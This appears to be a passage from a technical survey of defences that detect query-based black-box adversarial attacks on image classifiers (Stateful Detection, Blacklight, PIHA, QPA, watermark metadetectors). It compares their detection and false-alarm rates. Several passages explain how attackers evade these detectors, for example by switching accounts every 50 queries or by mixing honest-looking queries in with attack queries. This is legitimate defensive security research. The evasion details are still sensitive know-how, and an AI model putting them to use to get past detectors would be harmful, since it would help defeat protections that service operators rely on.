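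An attack's queries resemble one another because bisection keeps every query on one line, and the probes for estimating the normal are tiny changes to a single image. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than two random ImageNet photographs. The queries are less alike if the attacker accepts a larger perturbation and can stop earlier. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight detected every HopSkipJump attack when the limit on the perturbation was a typical change of 13 or 26 levels per pixel value, but only 40% of attacks when the limit was 51 levels, which is plainly visible.

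The premise about honest users is the most doubtful. A security camera pointed at a car park sends nearly identical stills all day. Photographers upload ten shots of the same face, and thousands of people may upload the same news picture in slightly different sizes. The operator can safely ignore exact copies if the classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, since an attacker then learns nothing new from a repeat. But stills from a video are seldom exact copies. The false-alarm rates reported below come mostly from collections of separate photographs, which contain few series of nearly identical images.

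Linking queries is easy if the attacker uses one account. If the detector keeps a separate history for each account, an attacker who switches to a new account starts with an empty history. Sharing one history across all accounts removes this advantage, but the detector then compares each user's pictures with everyone else's, which creates more chances for an accidental match. A detector built into a DVD player can't share its history unless the player is online.

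### Queries near the boundary

Watermarking researchers worked on this problem before classifier researchers did. Mauro Barni, Benedetta Tondi and two co-workers proposed two detectors in 2014, which Tondi and colleagues later summarised and extended. They call these detectors metadetectors because each sits above the watermark detector and examines its queries without changing its answers. When a metadetector finds an attack, the operator can ban the user or switch to a more complicated watermark detector. The randomised detectors described in the previous section can't detect attacks, so they don't allow the operator to respond this way.

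One of the two metadetectors flags an unusual number of queries close to the boundary. The operator can measure this because they see the score behind each answer. Suppose 1% of honest pictures have scores in a narrow band around the threshold. If honest queries are independent, about one in 13 million batches of 100 would have ten or more queries in the band. A bisection puts nearly all its queries in the band after the first few steps.

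This test makes no assumption about how the attacker searches, so it applies to any attack that stays near the boundary. It is less sensitive when honest and attacking queries arrive together. According to the group's 2015 analysis, detection is guaranteed only if the number of attacking queries grows faster than the logarithm of the number of values in the signal.

### Queries on a line

The other metadetector looks for images that lie on a line. If an attacker blends images $a$ and $b$ equally, the result is $(a+b)/2$ plus a little rounding noise. Subtracting half of $a$ and half of $b$ leaves only the noise. No such combination of three unrelated images cancels out.

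The 2014 version compares how probable the stored queries are under two models, one of honest users and one of a line search. In simulations with 20,000 values per signal, three queries were enough to detect the attack, with an estimated chance of missing it of about $10^{-50}$ and a false-alarm rate of about $10^{-20}$. Probabilities this small depend on the simulated values being independent and Gaussian, which is not true of real photographs.

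An attacker who knows about the metadetector may mix honest-looking queries in with the attack queries. The operator doesn't know which queries to test together, and trying every possible group quickly becomes impractical. Tondi and colleagues estimate that testing every possible group among only 50 queries would take more than 892 years at a million small problems per second.

They replace this search with a test on the covariance matrix, a table that shows how strongly each pair of queries varies together. Take two unrelated signals with a variance of 10, and their midpoint with added noise of variance 1. The covariance matrix is

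$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 & 5 \\ 0 & 10 & 5 \\ 5 & 5 & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is the lowest variance that any combination of the three signals can have when the squares of the weights add up to 1. Here it is 0.65, but it would be 10 for three unrelated signals. The operator can therefore detect the line from one number, without knowing which queries are on it. Tondi and colleagues also propose two tests that use all the eigenvalues. The smallest eigenvalue works best when each signal has many more values than there are queries in the batch.

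In the hardest simulation, they hid three aligned queries among 297 honest ones, with 400 values per signal. They report that the tests could still find them, though the margin is much narrower than in the small example. By random-matrix theory, chance correlations among 300 unrelated signals of this length reduce the smallest measured eigenvalue from 10 to about 0.18. With three aligned queries among the 300, it is about 0.13. Longer signals widen the gap, and real images have far more than 400 values.

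The operator also has to choose how many queries to examine at once. With a large batch, the attack may succeed before the test runs, but a small batch may contain too few of the attacker's aligned queries to detect the attack.

Results on real pictures were weaker. Tondi and colleagues cut 1,338 photographs into small greyscale blocks and examined batches of eight queries. In attacked batches, four of the eight came from a line search. They measured how well the smallest eigenvalue separated attacked batches from honest ones, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 0.69 (complete separation). The separation was 0.15 for blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and 0.26 for blocks of 64 by 64, so the two kinds of batch overlapped heavily. The trend suggests that attacks would be easier to detect on full-sized photographs, but they tested no blocks larger than 64 by 64. They also had to discard the flattest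 5% of blocks, because nearly featureless pictures can look like an attack.

Near-duplicate images cause the same problem. The difference between consecutive video stills is very small, so two stills from an honest user also produce a small eigenvalue, and the test can't distinguish them from a line search.

### Similar queries on one account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner built Stateful Detection for classifiers. It looks for similar queries without considering the shape of the search. They chose not to compare pixel values directly because slightly shifting or rotating a picture can put it far from the original in L2 distance. Storing whole images would also take more space and put users' privacy at risk.

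Their detector uses an encoder, a small neural network that turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. Training uses pairs of images. For a picture with code $e_i$ and an altered copy of it with code $e_p$, and for two different pictures with codes $e_j$ and $e_n$, the network minimises

$$\lVert e_i - e_p \rVert_2^2 + \max\left(0,\; m^2 - \lVert e_j - e_n \rVert_2^2\right).$$

The first term pulls the codes of similar pictures together, and the second pushes the codes of different pictures away from each other until they are at least $m$ apart. The altered copies include rotated, cropped and brightened versions, so the encoder learns to give a picture and its altered copies similar codes.

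For each new query, the detector finds the 50 closest codes in that account's history and averages their distances. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and deletes the history, and the operator closes the account, perhaps after a delay to hide which query caused the alarm. Averaging over more codes allows a higher threshold without more false alarms, but the benefit levels off at about 50.

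Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier and let each attack continue after every alarm, as if the attacker had opened a new account. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms. The label-only version of NES needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, but an attacker would have needed hundreds of accounts for the Boundary Attack and thousands for NES.

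Dividing queries by alarms gives 51 in both cases. The detector therefore raised alarms almost as early as it could, since it must store 50 queries before it can compare a new one with 50 neighbours. But an attacker can also make about 50 queries from each new account without being detected. ADBA-md's attack on ResNet-50, which averages 686 queries, would take about 14 accounts, and an attack of 100 queries would take two. Requiring a credit card or phone number for each account makes this more expensive, but offers less protection as attacks need fewer queries.

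The threshold allows a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or 50 alarms in 50,000 pictures, measured by sending the CIFAR-10 training pictures in random order. A picture agency that sent 50,000 similarly varied photographs from one account could expect about 50 alarms, and one is enough to lose the account. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate. The security camera would set off false alarms more often, because it could trigger one as soon as the detector had stored 50 similar stills.

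Storing the codes costs little. At 2 bytes per number, each code takes 512 bytes, so the codes for a customer who sent 1,800 pictures a minute for 100 hours would fill about 5.5 gigabytes. Storing them would have cost the operator $0.14 a month at Google's prices at the time. Searching the codes is more demanding, because the running time grows with the number stored.

### One history for all accounts

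Blacklight closes the gap between accounts by storing a short fingerprint of every query in one shared history. It handles each image in five steps:

1. It rounds every pixel value to a multiple of 50, so that very small changes usually disappear.
2. It writes the values out row by row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for large photographs.
3. It turns each run into a hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. A secret value mixed into the calculation prevents outsiders from predicting the result.
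4. It keeps the 50 hashes that rank highest in numerical order.
5. It compares these with all stored fingerprints and refuses the query if more than 25 match any one of them.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 runs of 20. Changing one value affects at most 20 runs, or 0.7% of them, so nearly all of the 50 hashes stay the same. Two images that share a certain fraction of their runs share about that fraction of the 50 hashes.

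Blacklight rejects suspicious queries but leaves accounts open. Li and colleagues chose this so that an honest user flagged by mistake loses one answer rather than the whole account. They also considered misleading the attacker with false answers, but that takes more computation, and the operator must ensure that no false answer accidentally helps the attacker.

In the Blacklight paper's tests on ImageNet, Blacklight detected HopSkipJump after an average of seven queries and flagged 98.3% of the attack's queries. It detected the Boundary Attack after 48 queries and flagged 94.9%. When Blacklight refused the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries on any of four data sets.

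In a comparison with Blacklight on CIFAR-10, Stateful Detection flagged only 1.0% to 1.8% of the attack queries, and attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. Stateful Detection can flag at most one query in 51, or 2%, because it deletes the history after every alarm and needs 50 stored queries before it can raise another. The comparison is a fair test for services where accounts are free, but it provides little evidence about services where accounts are expensive for attackers.

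Blacklight's false-alarm rate was below 0.1% on the test images. At a million legitimate queries a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 wrongly refused each day. Lowering the number of matches needed from 25 to 15 helped against larger perturbations but raised the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 from zero to 0.74%.

By a rough calculation, Blacklight would refuse the second of two stills from a camera's compressed video if they were identical except where a person had walked through a strip a quarter of the picture's width. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, about 32% of the runs touch this strip, so about 34 of the 50 hashes would still match. A service with security-camera customers would therefore have to exempt them or switch the detector off.

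Blacklight is fast enough for a busy service. On a desktop server, it compared a query with 100,000 stored fingerprints in a few milliseconds, and the time barely grew as more fingerprints were stored. By contrast, comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes. A fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes, at 32 bytes per hash, so a million of them fit in less than 2 gigabytes.

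The operator still has to empty the history periodically, for example once a day. Li and colleagues tested an attacker who stopped at every refusal and continued after the next reset. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump needed an average of 1,092 resets, or about three years at one reset per day. This estimate depends on the attack's queries being so easy to recognise that the attacker gets only about one useful answer per day.

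### Detection against false alarms

Every similarity detector needs a threshold, and a stricter one flags more attacks but also more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tried to establish how good this trade-off can be.

They begin with a simple detector that describes each image by $n$ features, rounds them to whole numbers, and raises an alarm when all of them equal those of an earlier query. The attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to every feature. Rounding hides a change smaller than 0.5 if the original value was a whole number, which is the most favourable case for the defender. If $P_d$ is the detection rate and $P_f$ the false-alarm rate, then

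$$P_d \leq 1 - (1 - P_f)\left[1 - \left(2\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{0.5}{\beta}\right) - 1\right)^n\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bracket is the chance that at least one feature changes after rounding. (The published formula instead has the chance that all of them change, which gives a much weaker limit.)

For 100 features and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the limit is almost 100% at $\beta = 0.1$ but only 29% at $\beta = 0.2$. Allowing ten times as many false alarms raises the limit at $\beta = 0.2$ by less than one percentage point. In this model, the spread of the attacker's queries affects the limit far more than the false-alarm rate does.

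Their second result covers detectors with a continuous measure of similarity. Suppose the distance between the features of two images is always between $K_L$ and $K_U$ times the distance between the images themselves. If $M$ is the average distance between two honest pictures, the detection rate can't exceed the probability that a probe is shorter than

$$\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-P_f}.$$

This limit is correct but very loose. Since $K_U/K_L$ is at least 1, the limit noticeably affects only probes about as long as the distance between two unrelated photographs, which no practical attack sends. It also hardly changes when the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. The theorem therefore can't explain the trade-off in existing detectors.

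Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA, a 2023 detector that fingerprints the pattern of hues in a blurred picture. They measured how often the detectors raised false alarms on up to a million images from each of two collections, and how often they caught noisy copies of 100 images. For both detectors, catching more of the noisy copies always meant more false alarms, and the trade-off got worse as the noise increased. On ImageNet, both performed poorly once the noise exceeded 0.01, or about 2.6 levels per pixel value.

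In the same experiments, gradients estimated from larger, more widely spread probes were less useful for increasing the classifier's error. It can therefore be enough for the operator to detect the small changes that give the best estimates, since the attacker is then left with worse ones.

### Detectors that study the whole sequence

Blacklight and PIHA compare a new query with each earlier one separately, so they miss a series in which each image is only moderately similar to the others. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) connects the queries in a network and examines the network's size and shape.

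The QPA system computes a PIHA fingerprint for each new query and links the query to the most similar earlier one. It leaves the query unlinked if that match is no closer than benign pictures usually are to one another. The history starts with about 1,000 benign pictures, which makes later benign queries less likely to be linked to one another.

QPA then adds up the similarities along the links in each connected group. Suppose an attack's queries form 500 links with a similarity of 0.3 each, while a few pictures from honest users form five links of 0.5 each. The totals are 150 and 2.5, so the attack stands out, whereas averaging would rank the honest group higher. A standard statistical test for outliers then picks out the groups with unusually large totals.

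A small neural network then checks the shape of these groups. An attack's group has a branching pattern because the attack sends successive batches of probes, each around a new image. Benign pictures that happen to match form no regular structure. However, the benign pictures used to train QPA's network were chosen at random and included no camera feeds. A day of stills from one camera would probably have a very large total, and the decision would depend on how the network classified an unfamiliar shape.

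The designers compared the three detectors on attacks that were not adapted to evade detection. The table shows the share of attack queries that each detector flagged.

| Data set | Attack | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 21% | 75% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 95% | 97% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | QEBA | 95% | 97% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | SurFree | 7% | 53% | 81% |
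| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 3% | 35% | 99% |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| ImageNet | QEBA | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| ImageNet | SurFree | 5% | 6% | 99% |

The older detectors work well against HopSkipJump and QEBA, which send tiny probes, but miss most queries from SurFree, which takes larger steps and sends no such probes. Label-only attacks therefore don't always send individual queries that resemble one another, even when the attacker isn't trying to avoid detection.

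Blacklight's 3% for the Boundary Attack on ImageNet is far below the 94.9% its own designers reported. The difference may come from the goal of the attack. Blacklight's designers tested targeted attacks, which took a median of 69,509 queries on ImageNet, whereas QPA's designers tested untargeted ones, which took 6,468 on average. Most of a long attack consists of very small steps, which are the easiest to recognise.

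Across all tests, QPA flagged 96% of attack queries and wrongly flagged 0.04% of honest ones. Blacklight flagged 71% of attack queries and PIHA 77%. QPA needs about 20 queries to detect an attack, while the others need five, because a group of queries has to reach a certain size before its shape is informative. Its designers trained the network on five recorded sequences from each attack algorithm, so these results show how well QPA recognises algorithms it was trained on. A new algorithm might leave a different pattern.

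Blacklight's false alarms in this comparison suggest that when users share a query history, one user's attack can cause the service to refuse other users' pictures. On handwritten digits, its false-alarm rate was at most 0.08% during five of the six attacks but 13% during the Boundary Attack. If the digits from honest users were comparable in each test, the extra alarms must have come from honest users' digits that matched the attacker's stored queries.

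QPA limits its overhead by keeping only the most suspicious groups in memory, moving the rest to disk and resetting everything once a day. Its reported throughput is up to 7.67 times that of the older detectors.

### Tests against attackers who adapt

Li, Zhang and colleagues report that attackers who adapt to similarity detectors have reached success rates of 99% or more. The designers had already tested their detectors against attempts at evasion. Chen, Carlini and Wagner tried several attacks meant to avoid Stateful Detection, and the most successful still set off 97 alarms on average. They estimated that completing that attack from one account without an alarm would cost about $1,500 in query fees, compared with about $20 on an unprotected service. Blacklight's designers tested it against attackers who knew about it, and it detected every attack that succeeded in those tests.

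QPA's designers also tested their system against two strategies that other researchers had developed to defeat detectors. With the stronger strategy, attacks succeeded 77.6% of the time against Blacklight, 87.7% against PIHA and 4.1% against QPA. This large improvement under the same conditions is good evidence that the whole sequence of queries contains information that single comparisons miss.

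The result is weaker evidence that QPA would withstand an attacker who studied it. Both strategies predate QPA, and their inventors designed them for use against detectors that compare a query with each earlier one separately. Blacklight also stopped every attack in its designers' main tests, but others later found a better strategy. Even if the 4.1% success rate held for an attacker who studied QPA, it would be an average over many pictures, and an attacker with 25 suitable pictures to choose from might still expect to succeed with one.
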